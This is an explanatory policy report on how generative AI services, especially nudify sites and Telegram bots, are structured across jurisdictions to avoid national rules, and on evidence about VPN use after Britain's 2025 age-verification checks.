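# Regulatory arbitrage in generative AI hosting, and how governments respond

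## What does it mean for an AI generation service to move offshore?

Regulatory arbitrage means locating all or part of a business so that a stricter law does not apply or the authorities cannot enforce it. Bookmakers, banks and shipowners did this long before software companies. In generative AI, the business is a generation service, meaning a website, app, bot or programming interface that uses an AI model to produce text, images, audio or video on request. Government restrictions on what these services may produce differ by country. A provider that finds one country's rules too burdensome can obey them anyway, offer a separate version there, leave that market, or keep serving it from another country.

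People call that last course moving "offshore", meaning outside the territory of the government whose rules are at issue. A generation service has at least eight parts, and each can be in a different country, although the phrase suggests a single thing crossing a border.

### The parts of a service

Take an invented image generator with customers in Britain. Its owner could arrange it like this.

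| Part | What it does | Location in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Owns the service and signs its contracts; the body a court would fine | Cyprus |
| Staff | Write the code, run the service, answer complaints | Poland |
| Domain name | The web address, which the owner rents through a registrar | Canada |
| Content delivery network (CDN) | A company such as Cloudflare that stands between the site and its visitors, speeds it up, protects it and often hides where its server is | United States |
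| Servers | The computers on which the website and the model run | Malaysia |
| Model weights | The file of trained parameters that turns a request into an image | France (the developer), with a copy on the servers |
| Payment channel | The firm that collects customers' money | Singapore |
| Users | The people who send requests | Britain |

In this case, a British regulator can reach only the users. The owner needed no special skill to arrange this, since registrars, data centres and payment firms routinely sell to foreign customers. The model may be the easiest part to place offshore. Training one takes a great deal of hardware, but inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, takes far less. If the developer has published the weights, as with an open-weight model, the owner can copy them to any suitable computer.

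In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagined a similar firm, modelled on offshore finance, in which a Bermuda holding company licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. Real cases look much the same. A New Jersey teenager is suing ClothOff, a nudify service that turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes. According to Indicator, her complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two alleged operators in Minsk.

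Owners can also move some parts of a service and leave the rest, so a statement that a service "moved offshore" is incomplete without naming the part that moved. British bookmakers made partial moves after 2008, and this report returns to them because their case is unusually well documented. According to Computing's *William Hill shifts online set-up to Gibraltar*, William Hill switched the data centres behind its internet sports book to Gibraltar overnight. Its rival Ladbrokes moved its online arm and kept its British retail business. The UK Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill* (2012) described operators that licensed different products in different countries and sold them all from one branded homepage, often without the customer knowing.

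### Where the provider sits, or where people use the service

How a government words its rule determines which parts of a service matter in law. An establishment rule binds providers that have a company, staff or equipment inside the territory. A rule with extraterritorial scope binds any provider with users there, wherever the provider is based.

Under Britain's Gambling Act 2005, an online gambling operator needed a British licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. Ministers chose this rule because they thought a ban impractical and hoped that well-run British sites would raise standards elsewhere. Gambling duty also depended on location, so an operator abroad paid none on its profits from British customers. By 2012, UK duty covered only about 10% of remote gambling by UK customers, according to HM Treasury's *Taxing remote gambling on a place of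 consumption basis* (2012).

Parliament then changed the test. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's notes on the *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014) explain that an operator with no equipment in Britain now needs a licence if people there use its site and it knows, or should know, that they do. An operator without a licence has to keep British customers out. Gambling duty changed in parallel. The Treasury accepted that no operator can locate every customer exactly, and proposed asking for reasonable steps, such as checking internet and payment addresses.

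The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has the same wide reach. Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, whether or not the provider is established there. The Act also applies to providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output.

Rules of this kind remove the legal benefit of moving. The owner of the invented image generator could move its company from Cyprus to Panama and its servers from Malaysia to Iceland, and a rule that follows British users would still apply. In an American case described in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law could not cover conduct on remote servers. The court let the case proceed because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them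 through an Illinois internet address.

Moving offshore still makes the law harder to enforce in practice, because someone has to find the operator, serve the court papers, win an order and collect the money. In the ClothOff case, Indicator expects the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle, because it makes them hard to serve.

Moving offshore can also still bring some legal advantage when part of a law that reaches abroad depends on another rule that applies only at home. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and Europeans could then search the result. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), see a parallel in the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Whether that law covers training done outside the EU is an open question. Yew and colleagues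 add schemes such as having a person abroad read the model's output and pass on only a decision. They present these as hypotheses, and found little documentation yet of firms doing such things in response to the Act.

### The four choices, and the government's reply

A provider facing a new rule can:

- comply, changing the service to fit the rule;
- split the product, with a restricted version for that country and the ordinary one elsewhere;
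- withdraw, usually by geoblocking, which means refusing visitors who appear to be in the country;
- evade, by serving the country from a place where the rule does not apply or the authorities cannot enforce it.

Lancieri and colleagues model the interaction between governments and companies as a game in three steps. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, because it has police, inspectors and information there. Companies then comply or evade. They treat splitting as a costly form of compliance, and withdrawal as the result when both complying and evading cost too much. The cost of evasion depends heavily on the product. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad must still bring cars through a port, where customs officers can seize them, but a website has no goods to seize at the border. In the last step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond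 its territory, and the steps may then repeat.

Their clearest example of that extension is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. The Act requires American companies to hand over data in response to a valid warrant or subpoena, wherever they store it.

The game can end in four ways: no regulation, general compliance, a mixture in which some firms comply and others successfully evade, or withdrawal. The article describes evasion as "relatively rare", partly because companies anticipate the government's response, but gives no count. In a later summary, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that "often" some companies comply while others evade. Both claims can be true if few firms in each market evade but most markets have a few that do.

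The model works better on firms with assets that the government can reach. The CLOUD Act worked on Microsoft because Microsoft is an American company with assets in the United States, but an operator in Minsk with no property in New Jersey has little reason to fear a broader New Jersey statute.

### Race to the bottom and California effect

Some governments profit when companies evade other countries' rules. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Ireland offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation and gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. Nussbaum points to shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape safety, tax and labour rules. A race to the bottom occurs when governments keep loosening their rules to attract or keep companies. The United Nations University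 has published a warning about such a race under the name "AI governance arbitrage".

Competition can also push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to build cleaner cars, and other states adopted the limits. The EU's counterpart is the Brussels effect. For example, Apple put USB-C ports in its phones worldwide after the EU required them in phones sold there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites earlier work by Genschel and Plümper on how regulatory competition can raise the level of regulation.

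If a rule depends on where production happens, a company can escape it by moving production abroad while keeping its customers, and other governments have a reason to offer it a home. Moving production does not exempt a company from a rule that depends on where its customers are. A large market with such a rule can raise standards across the whole industry, provided that making one version of the product is cheaper than making two and that the government can actually keep violators out.

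Bertuzzi and Miller (2026), in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'*, say California has influence over AI because most of the leading AI companies are based there, while Europe's influence comes from the size of its market. If those companies left, California's influence would weaken but Europe's would not.

### When evasion pays

A simple condition combines these forces. Let R be a provider's yearly revenue from a country and C the yearly cost of complying with the country's rule, including any sales lost because compliance makes the product worse. Let q be the share of that revenue the provider would lose if the government had it blocked, and M the cost of moving, spread over the years the move lasts. Let p be the chance of a penalty and F its size, so the expected penalty is pF.

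A provider that complies keeps R − C. A provider that evades keeps (1 − q)R − M − pF. Evasion pays better when

**C > qR + M + pF**

As an invented example, a general chatbot earns R = 100 in the country, and complying costs C = 8. Blocking would remove 40% of its revenue (q = 0.4), moving would cost M = 5, and the expected penalty is pF = 10. The right-hand side is 40 + 5 + 10 = 55, far above 8, so the chatbot complies and keeps 92, compared with 45 if it evaded. Evasion would be more profitable only if compliance cost more than 55.

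Another example is a service whose whole product the country bans. It earns only R = 1, and C = 1 as well because obeying would leave it nothing to sell. With q = 0.3, M = 0.05 and pF = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.45, so the service evades and keeps 0.55, whereas it would earn nothing by obeying. Blocking alone would have to remove more than 85% of the revenue to make obeying the better choice.

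Withdrawal is best when complying and evading would both lose money. A provider with R = 10, C = 12 and the chatbot's other figures would lose 2 by complying and 9 by evading, so it would withdraw.

Under an establishment rule, the law no longer applies once the provider has moved, so there is nothing to block or punish and the condition shrinks to C > M. The chatbot, with C = 8 and M = 5, would now move. This is roughly what happened with Britain's bookmakers, which were large, well-known firms. The International Business Times' *William Hill telephone betting to go to Gibraltar to avoid high taxes* put the cost of moving that business at about £7 million and the saving at £4 million to £7 million a year, so the move would pay for itself in under two years.

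For the AI Act, Yew and colleagues quote estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. With a €35 million fine, a chance of punishment just above 1% would make the expected fine larger than the compliance cost, even without blocking. The Act reserves its top fine for prohibited practices, and at the next tier, €15 million, the threshold is a little under 3%. But F includes only what a government can collect, so it may be close to zero for an anonymous company with no assets in Europe. M is zero for a service that was abroad from the start, which can evade regulation by staying where it is.

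### Did the rule cause the move?

An offshore location is weak evidence of arbitrage. Most leading AI companies are in California because they started there, and to a British regulator all of them are offshore. Owners also choose locations for tax, cheap electricity or the founders' convenience, and a CDN may hide where the server is. A rule can also displace users without moving any provider, when people leave a service that complies for a foreign one that already existed. To a government, this displacement can look just like relocation.

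Arguing that a rule caused part of a service to move offshore requires a record of where that part was before, a move date consistent with when the rule was announced or took effect, and a comparison with similar services or markets that the rule did not affect.

Facebook's 2018 change meets all three conditions. Its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish headquarters, which would have brought almost 1.9 billion people under the EU's new data protection law, the GDPR. Reuters (2018) reported the planned change in *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* the month before the law took effect. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach* reported that the company was moving 1.5 billion members in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, while European users stayed with the Irish company. We would expect this split under the cost condition,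 because the GDPR covered Europeans wherever their contracts were held, but covered everyone else only through the Irish company.

The bookmakers are a less clear case. Their earlier location is known and their motive is on record, but the tax gap alone doesn't explain when they left. City A.M.'s *Ladbrokes chases William Hill in the exodus to Gibraltar as profits slump* put the tax at 15% at home and 1.5% offshore, and the saving to Ladbrokes at £7 million a year. But according to The Independent's *Jackpot! Bookies avoid £1bn tax*, the 15% rate dated from 2001, when it replaced a duty on stakes that looked heavier. The big bookmakers then brought their operations home, reportedly under a gentlemen's agreement with the Chancellor. They left again in 2009, when the rate was still 15% but rivals in tax havens were undercutting them. The tax gap probably caused the exodus, but competition seems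 to have determined when it happened. Spread betting duty also applied only to bets supplied from the UK, yet the Treasury found in 2012 that the firms offering spread betting were mostly based there. They answered to a different regulator, the Financial Services Authority, which may be why they stayed.

Generation services rarely leave a record as good as either of these. Finding a hundred banned image generators on foreign servers shows only where they are now. To conclude that they fled the ban, a researcher would also need to know where they were hosted before it and how many lawful sites rent space in the same data centres.

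## Where are nudify services based and hosted?

Researchers have put more effort into locating nudify services than into locating any other kind of generation service. The largest survey is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, published in July 2026 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online abuse. ISD produced it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

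### How ISD built its sample

ISD's analysts searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", then followed links from the results to further sites. They also ran keyword searches through two social media monitoring tools and collected the links people had posted. An analyst then checked by hand that each site could make sexualised images from an uploaded photo. This process identified 181 websites.

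The sample includes face-swap sites, photo editors and clothes-changing tools that lack safeguards, but excludes AI companions and sites that mostly generate fictional people. Some of the 181 may therefore be ordinary image editors whose owners never intended to hide.

In March 2026 ISD ran an automated check on every site, gathering several kinds of public record:

- WHOIS data, which give a domain's registrar and, unless someone has hidden it, its owner;
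- DNS records, which tell a browser what network address to contact;
- the site's certificate, a file that lets a browser confirm the site's identity and encrypt the connection;
- HTTP headers, the technical notes a server sends with each page, which often reveal the CDN in use.

The automated check got responses from 154 of the 181 sites. The others were offline or could not be measured automatically. Analysts then opened 28 of the busier sites in a browser, read their payment pages and terms of service, and followed their links to other sites. All of ISD's information about companies comes from this manual reading, because the automated check collected only technical data.

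### How many people use them

ISD took its traffic figures from SimilarWeb, which estimates visits with a model rather than counting them. The sites drew an estimated 40.1 million unique visitors a month on average between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest drew more than 9 million. SimilarWeb had no figure for 21 sites, and the total probably counts a person who used three sites three times.

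The ten largest sites received 161 million visits from December to February. Just over half came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. About 3.1 million visits, or 2%, appeared to come from the UK, though ISD warns that VPNs distort any figure for a single country.

These numbers are weak evidence of a boom, because the 2023, 2025 and 2026 counts used lists of sites that differ in length and method. ISD cites a 2023 count by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, of 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers. An earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025. Average traffic per site was about 700,000 in 2023, slightly less in 2025 and only 250,000 in 2026, so the newest total includes many small sites that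 earlier researchers probably did not count.

A longer list of sites can't easily explain the higher traffic at the busiest one, though. The busiest site in May 2025 had almost 4 million visits, while the busiest in the later survey had more than twice as many unique visitors, a measure that is normally lower than visits. Either the largest services grew considerably in under a year or the earlier search missed the market leader.

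### American companies in front

Most of these sites reach their visitors through a handful of large technology companies.

| Service | Provider | Share of the 181 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery and protection from attack | Cloudflare | 104 sites (58%) |
| Front-end hosting and delivery | Vercel | 28 sites (16%) |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 65 sites (36%) |
| Domain registration | GoDaddy | about 12% |
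| Domain registration | Cloudflare | about 12% |
| Certificates | Google Trust Services | 58% |
| Certificates | Let's Encrypt | 31% |
| Managing tracking and analytics code | Google Tag Manager | 93 sites (51%) |

Every provider in the table is American. ISD stresses that nothing suggests they know what these customers sell.

Ordinary websites use the same companies, but ISD gives no baseline for comparison. Roughly a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, well below the 58% here. The higher share is consistent with operators expecting attacks and wanting to conceal their servers, although new sites of every kind may also be more likely to use Cloudflare. The certificate figures probably add little, because Cloudflare automatically obtains certificates for its customers and Google Trust Services is one of its suppliers. Google's 58% may largely consist of the same sites as Cloudflare's 58%.

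An earlier review of 85 nudify sites, led by the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos for the publication Indicator in 2025, had similar findings. The researchers inspected the sites' source code and concluded that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them (73%). Users could log in to 53 of the sites through Google's sign-on service.

In ISD's sample, Cloudflare and Vercel together also account for 73%. The match is partly luck, since the two studies used different lists and methods. Some of the same dependence may also appear under different names, because Vercel runs largely on Amazon's cloud. Still, in both studies, two American companies account for about three-quarters of the sites.

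These providers attract operators because they are convenient. They sell to almost anyone with an email address, often start with a free plan, and require little proof of identity. ISD found that the typical site uses the same software as any new online business, so its owner can quickly relaunch it at another address if a registrar cancels the domain.

Much of the equipment that delivers these sites is therefore in the United States, even if the companies and staff are offshore. The providers are foreign to Britain, but Cloudflare has data centres there, so a British visitor may well receive a page from a machine in the same city.

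### What a CDN hides

None of this reveals where the operator's own servers are. When someone opens a site that uses Cloudflare, the following happens:

1. The browser looks up the domain and receives one of Cloudflare's addresses.
2. It connects to a nearby Cloudflare data centre.
3. Cloudflare fetches the page from the operator's machine, called the origin server, unless it already holds a copy.
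4. Cloudflare passes the page to the visitor.

For 104 of the 181 sites, ISD could identify the company whose servers sat in front of the site but had no direct way to locate the origin server. Visitors cannot see that server's address, and public records do not show it.

The image model may run in a different place from the website. Image models need specialised chips, and Vercel's service is built for web pages and light code, so the 28 sites on Vercel almost certainly send each photo to another computer for processing. That computer may not belong to the site's owner. According to Indicator, the New Jersey complaint against ClothOff alleges that several other nudify sites work through ClothOff's programming interface. If so, a survey could record half a dozen websites in different places when one model, on servers nobody has located, produces all their images.

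### Company names and hidden owners

Privacy services concealed the owner's name on 144 of the 181 domains (80%). Registrars now conceal personal details for many ordinary customers by default, so this figure alone doesn't show that nudify site owners are more evasive than other domain owners.

ISD therefore looked for signs of common ownership. It compared the small icons that appear in browser tabs, using software that reduces each icon file to a short fingerprint. Sites with identical fingerprints are using the same file, and this method found at least 12 groups of related domains. ISD also found five groups that shared a network address, five matches between contact email addresses, and three cases in which terms of service confirmed a common owner. These groups may overlap, so their total is not a count of operators.

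Some of the links between domains are also stronger than others. Nine domains shared both an icon and an IP address, which is hard to explain by chance. Another ten shared only an IP address at Vercel, where many unrelated customers can have the same one. Even an identical icon could mean that two operators bought the same ready-made site. But the general finding that there are fewer operators than websites is well supported. One operator ran a main site, a second site with a similar name, and three X accounts aimed at audiences of different gender or sexual orientation. ISD thinks operators also keep spare domains in case they lose one.

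ISD identified only 14 companies across the whole sample, with registrations in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It reports that none was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership and governance. That could mean a company was spread over several countries or was in one country but kept its owners secret, and ISD doesn't say how many fell into each group.

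ISD's most detailed example is one of the busiest sites, which has registrations in Belize and England, including one at a residential address in Norwich. Its terms of service specify Estonian law. ISD thinks the English company makes it easier to take payments, Belize conceals the owners, and Estonia offers convenient rules for foreigners who run digital businesses remotely. Because one company collects the customers' money while another provides the service, a victim who sues the English company may find that it never processed the photograph.

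ISD concludes that evading regulation is a consistent feature of the business. The pattern fits this conclusion, but the sample of 14 companies is small and skewed, because analysts could find only operators that named a company on their site. The others may be better hidden, or may be individuals who never formed a company.

For a smaller test, *10 Nudify websites examined*, dated November 2025, the Dutch foundation Offlimits took ten sites from the top of online lists that promote such services and tried them with AI-made pictures of women and girls. Few blocked the pictures of minors. Here too, most sites gave no information about who ran them, but three named a company, one each in England, Germany and China.

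Unlike the rest, the Chinese company's site also offered tools such as a watermark remover, and it returned an error when the tester asked for a nude, though it would put the person in lingerie. It looks more like a general photo editor with weak safeguards than a nudify business with a Chinese front. The English company owned two almost identical sites.

England and Germany both have public company registers, so these two cases don't fit well with ISD's finding. However, the samples differ, and Offlimits reported what each site stated about its owner without investigating further. Secrecy can also expose a provider to more regulators. Offlimits argues that the EU's Digital Services Act requires a provider to disclose who it is and name a legal representative in the EU, and that if it doesn't, the authorities of every member state may act against it.

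### ClothOff, traced part by part

ClothOff shows that a company name can prove little. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (February 2024) examined four brands: ClothOff, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes. Each had copies of its site at many web addresses with the same name but different endings.

The reporters linked the brands through their websites and hosting records. The sites had nearly identical designs, their payment pages used the same template, and some Undress addresses forwarded visitors to ClothOff. In the hosting records, the reporters found 35 domains, including ClothOff, Undress and similar names, on one dedicated server, a machine that serves a single customer. Most of the 35 resolved to that server on the same two dates in 2023. This is better evidence of common control than a shared Vercel address, since unrelated businesses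 don't normally share a dedicated server.

The company names led in several directions at once. Combining Bellingcat's findings with the later New Jersey complaint gives this picture.

| Part of the service | Apparent location | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company named on the main ClothOff site | Estonia | Site text matched to the Estonian register; the company's owner denies any connection |
| Companies named on the sister sites | England (two companies) | Site text matched to the British register |
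| Later company named by DrawNudes | Florida | Site text matched to state records |
| Company named on three payment pages | United Arab Emirates | Copyright notice; reporters could not look up the owner |
| Company sued in 2025 | British Virgin Islands | Court complaint |
| Alleged operators | Minsk, Belarus | Court complaint, after reporting by The Guardian |
| Servers | Country not established | Hosting records for one dedicated server |

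Britain's public company register lists owners for two English companies. The only listed owner of one was a woman from Latvia who had since moved to Thailand, and the listed owner of the other was a man living in Ukraine. Both companies used virtual offices in London, and neither person answered Bellingcat's questions. A company's listed owner is not always the person who controls it or takes the profit.

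The Estonian entry is even less reliable. A year after publication, the company's owner told Bellingcat that the site was using its name without authorisation, that the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users, and that the people responsible were scammers. If that is true, it was wrong to count ClothOff as an Estonian business, and some of the companies in ISD's and Offlimits' samples may be mislabelled in the same way. ClothOff also supplied a fake chief executive, whom an AI blog interviewed by email and whose portrait appears to be AI-generated.

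The business seems to have been growing by 2025. A former employee told Der Spiegel that the operators had bought rival services (Belanger, 2025, *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*). Indicator reported that ClothOff says it blocks any attempt to make images of minors or of people who have not consented.

### Services that website surveys miss

Many nudify services run as bots on the messaging app Telegram and have no website. A user sends a photo in a chat and gets an altered one back. The operator's computer communicates with Telegram's servers and never directly with the user, so there is no domain, certificate or CDN to look up.

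ISD searched Telegram separately. It began with 901 possible channels, kept 148 that clearly concerned the subject, and found at least 36 bots that made the images themselves. Bots often listed backup bots or a website in case Telegram removed them.

Demand for nudify bots on Telegram seems to be high. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* describes an analysis by the research group AI Forensics of almost 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels. Nudify bots were among the services members wanted most, and the word "bot" appeared 16,232 times, though some of those mentions may not refer to nudifying.

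The automated check also undercounted Telegram use on the sites it covered. It detected references to Telegram on only 15 of the 181, but when analysts opened the 28 busiest by hand, a clear majority had Telegram channels, bots or affiliate groups. Busy sites may advertise more widely than small ones, but software that reads only part of a site will also miss some references. ISD warns that its methods mostly miss private groups on Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp, as well as people who download an open-weight model and make the images on their own computers.

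### Did a law cause any of them to move?

ISD's survey can't show regulatory arbitrage because it records the sites at one point in time. The other studies also lack the dated move and comparison group needed to show it. Together, though, the studies contain some clues about how operators behave when laws tighten.

Since 25 July 2025, Britain has required sites that carry pornography to verify that British visitors are adults. On 1 April 2026, 163 of ISD's 181 sites still appeared to be accessible from the UK. Two of these checked age properly, 61 only asked visitors to click a button, and 100 had no check. The other 18 may have withdrawn from Britain or gone offline. Most sites carried on as before, as the cost condition predicts for services already abroad.

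Operators could probably have blocked British visitors, since ClothOff and its sister sites already offered different payment methods depending on a visitor's network address and country. MrDeepFakes, one of the most popular websites for deepfake pornography, did start blocking British visitors in April 2024, after a proposal to outlaw making such material without consent. This is the clearest link in this field between a legal change and a site's behaviour, but it is a single case, and MrDeepFakes mainly shared finished videos rather than providing a nudify service.

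Operators also don't seem to choose countries for their lenient laws on fake nudes. Two English companies appeared on ClothOff's sister sites around the time Parliament made it illegal to share such images. In 2026, after several more British measures, ISD still found an English company behind one of the busiest services. During Bellingcat's investigation, DrawNudes replaced the company listed on its website with one in Florida. An English or American company helps a business look respectable to customers and payment firms, and local law matters much less to operators who expect that nobody will find them.

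Lawsuits and public criticism have had mixed effects. San Francisco's city attorney sued ClothOff and 15 other sites in August 2024. The former employee told Der Spiegel that ClothOff's operators seemed unimpressed and bought up their rivals after the suit, according to Belanger. That rests on one insider's account. In 2019, by contrast, the creator of DeepNude, an early nudify app, took it down the day after an article about it appeared. Requests for such images on the forum 4chan then jumped, peaking at 4,705 mentions the following week.

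Something similar happened in August 2021, when the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on another app. Google searches for the app rose. The original later disappeared, but an identical replacement was working when Puglielli and Craanen checked in 2025. New services also advertise under the names of defunct ones to attract people still searching for them. In these cases an operator quit and others took over the customers. A list of live sites would have looked much the same before and after, even though no operator had relocated.

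A proper test is feasible using the dates of two changes in British law. Creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, became a crime on 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, which makes it an offence to supply nudify tools, received royal assent on 29 April. ISD ran its automated checks between those dates. Its traffic figures are averages over the four months around the February change, so they would hide any drop, but its March records could serve as a baseline for the April law.

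A researcher could look up the same 181 addresses again, see which had changed their registrar, CDN or named company, and compare sites with many British visitors to sites with few. Historical hosting records like those Bellingcat used would extend the comparison to before February. Even then, a service that moved its origin server to another country but stayed behind Cloudflare would look as if it had not moved.

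## Do users get around national rules with VPNs?

After MrDeepFakes blocked British visitors in 2024, a Briton who still wanted the site could either use a virtual private network (VPN) or find a similar site that had never blocked anyone. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so a website records the server's internet address instead of the user's and treats someone using a Dutch server as a visitor from the Netherlands. Governments need different remedies for the two, because VPN users get past a provider that obeys the rule, while people who switch sites take their traffic to a provider that ignores it.

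Economists have closely studied only one restriction on a generative AI service, Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT. There is far more evidence about restrictions on pornography sites, which, like nudify services, are easy to replace and often run from abroad.

### Britain's age checks of July 2025

Since 25 July 2025, the child-safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act have required pornography sites to check users' ages. Sites must use a reliable method, such as estimating age from a selfie or matching a face to a photo ID, not just a tick box. If a site checks only visitors who appear to be in Britain, users there can avoid the check by setting a VPN to another country.

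Some people signed up for a VPN within minutes. According to TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025), Proton VPN recorded hourly sign-ups more than 1,400% above normal from midnight that Friday, and a second jump from 9 a.m. That is more than fifteen times the usual rate, but without a starting number we can't tell how many people signed up.

Estimates differ on whether the surge lasted. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, first reported that daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) replaced those figures with estimates from a different supplier, SimilarWeb, which show daily users rising from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million in May 2026, the latest data. That is an increase of a million, compared with about 150,000 in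 the first series. So large a revision is a reason to treat any single VPN estimate with caution.

TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reported that Pornhub's owner, Aylo, told the BBC that visits from Britain had fallen by 77%. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*, drawing on Ofcom's annual study of internet use, reported that Pornhub's British audience fell by 1.5 million people over the year. Both can be right, since someone who now visits monthly instead of daily still counts as part of the audience. Ofcom estimates that daily visitors across about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third.

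### What each figure counts

The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, reported five million extra checks a day. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Online Safety Act* (2025), took this as a sign that most services were not facing wholesale avoidance. The figures in this debate measure different things, and most came from businesses with a stake in the answer.

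| Figure | What it counts | What it misses | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups up over 1,400% | New accounts at one company | Whether people kept using the VPN, and for what | Proton, which sells VPNs |
| Over 10 million VPN downloads in the first half of 2025 | App installations | The effect of the checks, which began after June | Cybernews, a technology news site |
| 2.2 million daily VPN users | People opening a VPN app on a phone | VPNs on computers, and the reason for use | SimilarWeb, for Ofcom |
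| 77% fall in visits | Visits that appear to come from Britain | Britons using a VPN | Aylo, which lost the visits |
| Five million extra checks a day | Age checks | People who saw a check and left | The trade body for companies that sell checks |

A VPN company gains customers if people believe everyone is evading the checks. A spokeswoman for the company behind NordVPN told TechRadar it was naive to think users had stopped watching, and the same article recommended NordVPN and Proton VPN. Aylo benefits if regulators believe the rule drives its visitors to rivals that ignore it. The numbers may still be accurate, but each business publicised the measure that suited it.

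Ofcom got a better count of age checks by using its legal powers to obtain records from 32 services. These services completed 69 million checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous half-year. This is about 375,000 a day, roughly a tenth of the trade body's figure, but the two may not conflict because Ofcom's sample omits most of the market. Checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because many sites store the result of a user's first check.

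Counts of completed age checks do not show how many people refused. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal directly in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, a web experiment that hid its purpose from 1,635 adults who were trying to reach R-rated content. Almost everyone (99%) completed a tick-box check, 51% completed a facial age estimate, and only 23% to 27% completed a check that required a government ID. At the rates for facial and ID checks, a site could lose about half its visitors or more even if none of them installed a VPN.

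Some of those visitors went elsewhere, though Ofcom found less growth at sites ignoring the rule than Aylo, which said their traffic had grown "exponentially". Ofcom followed 58 pornography sites whose position on age checks had not changed since July 2025. Visitors to the sites with checks fell sharply, while traffic to the sites without checks stayed roughly level overall. Ten of the 17 sites without checks grew, by 8% to 365%, and the largest percentage gains were at sites that had been very small. One went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

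Users may still be drifting slowly towards sites without age checks. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks, ten blocked British visitors, and 26 did neither. Ofcom noted that the number with checks had been falling since January because sites without them were climbing into the top 100. About 90% of the busiest sites had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with little traffic.

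The people missing from the total may have quit, cut down or started using a VPN. SimilarWeb captures someone who turns on a VPN after starting to browse but misses anyone already connected. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography, so some of the decline is probably real. In June 2026 a member of the public asked Ofcom for its underlying evidence on VPNs and displacement. Ofcom refused because finding the material would take more than 18 hours of staff time (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

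### Are children using VPNs to avoid the checks?

Surveys disagree widely on how many children use a VPN. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 that the online safety organisation Internet Matters ran in October and November 2025. In the survey, 8% had used a VPN in the past year, with no significant change over two years. Of those users, 16%, or about 13 children, had wanted restricted adult content.

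The government's own survey, BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), found that 22% of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the last three months. It was carried out through online panels in May 2026. Ofcom's March 2026 survey of the same age group found 25% over six months. Internet Matters found much lower use, at 11% of 15- to 17-year-olds over a full year, while BMG found 25% among 16- and 17-year-olds over three months. Age therefore doesn't explain the gap, which probably comes from differences in question wording or in the panels.

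Internet Matters repeats its survey, so the results are better evidence of the trend in children's VPN use than of its level. But a survey of 1,000 children could easily miss a rise of two percentage points. Of the parents Ofcom surveyed in October 2025, 4% said their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months. A modest rise would fit all of these results.

Fewer children use VPNs specifically to get around age limits. In Ofcom's survey, 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. BMG found that 7% of all children used a VPN to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, and 10% had got past a check by changing their apparent location. Children may hide this from an interviewer, particularly when a parent has just handed them the device, so the true figures are probably higher.

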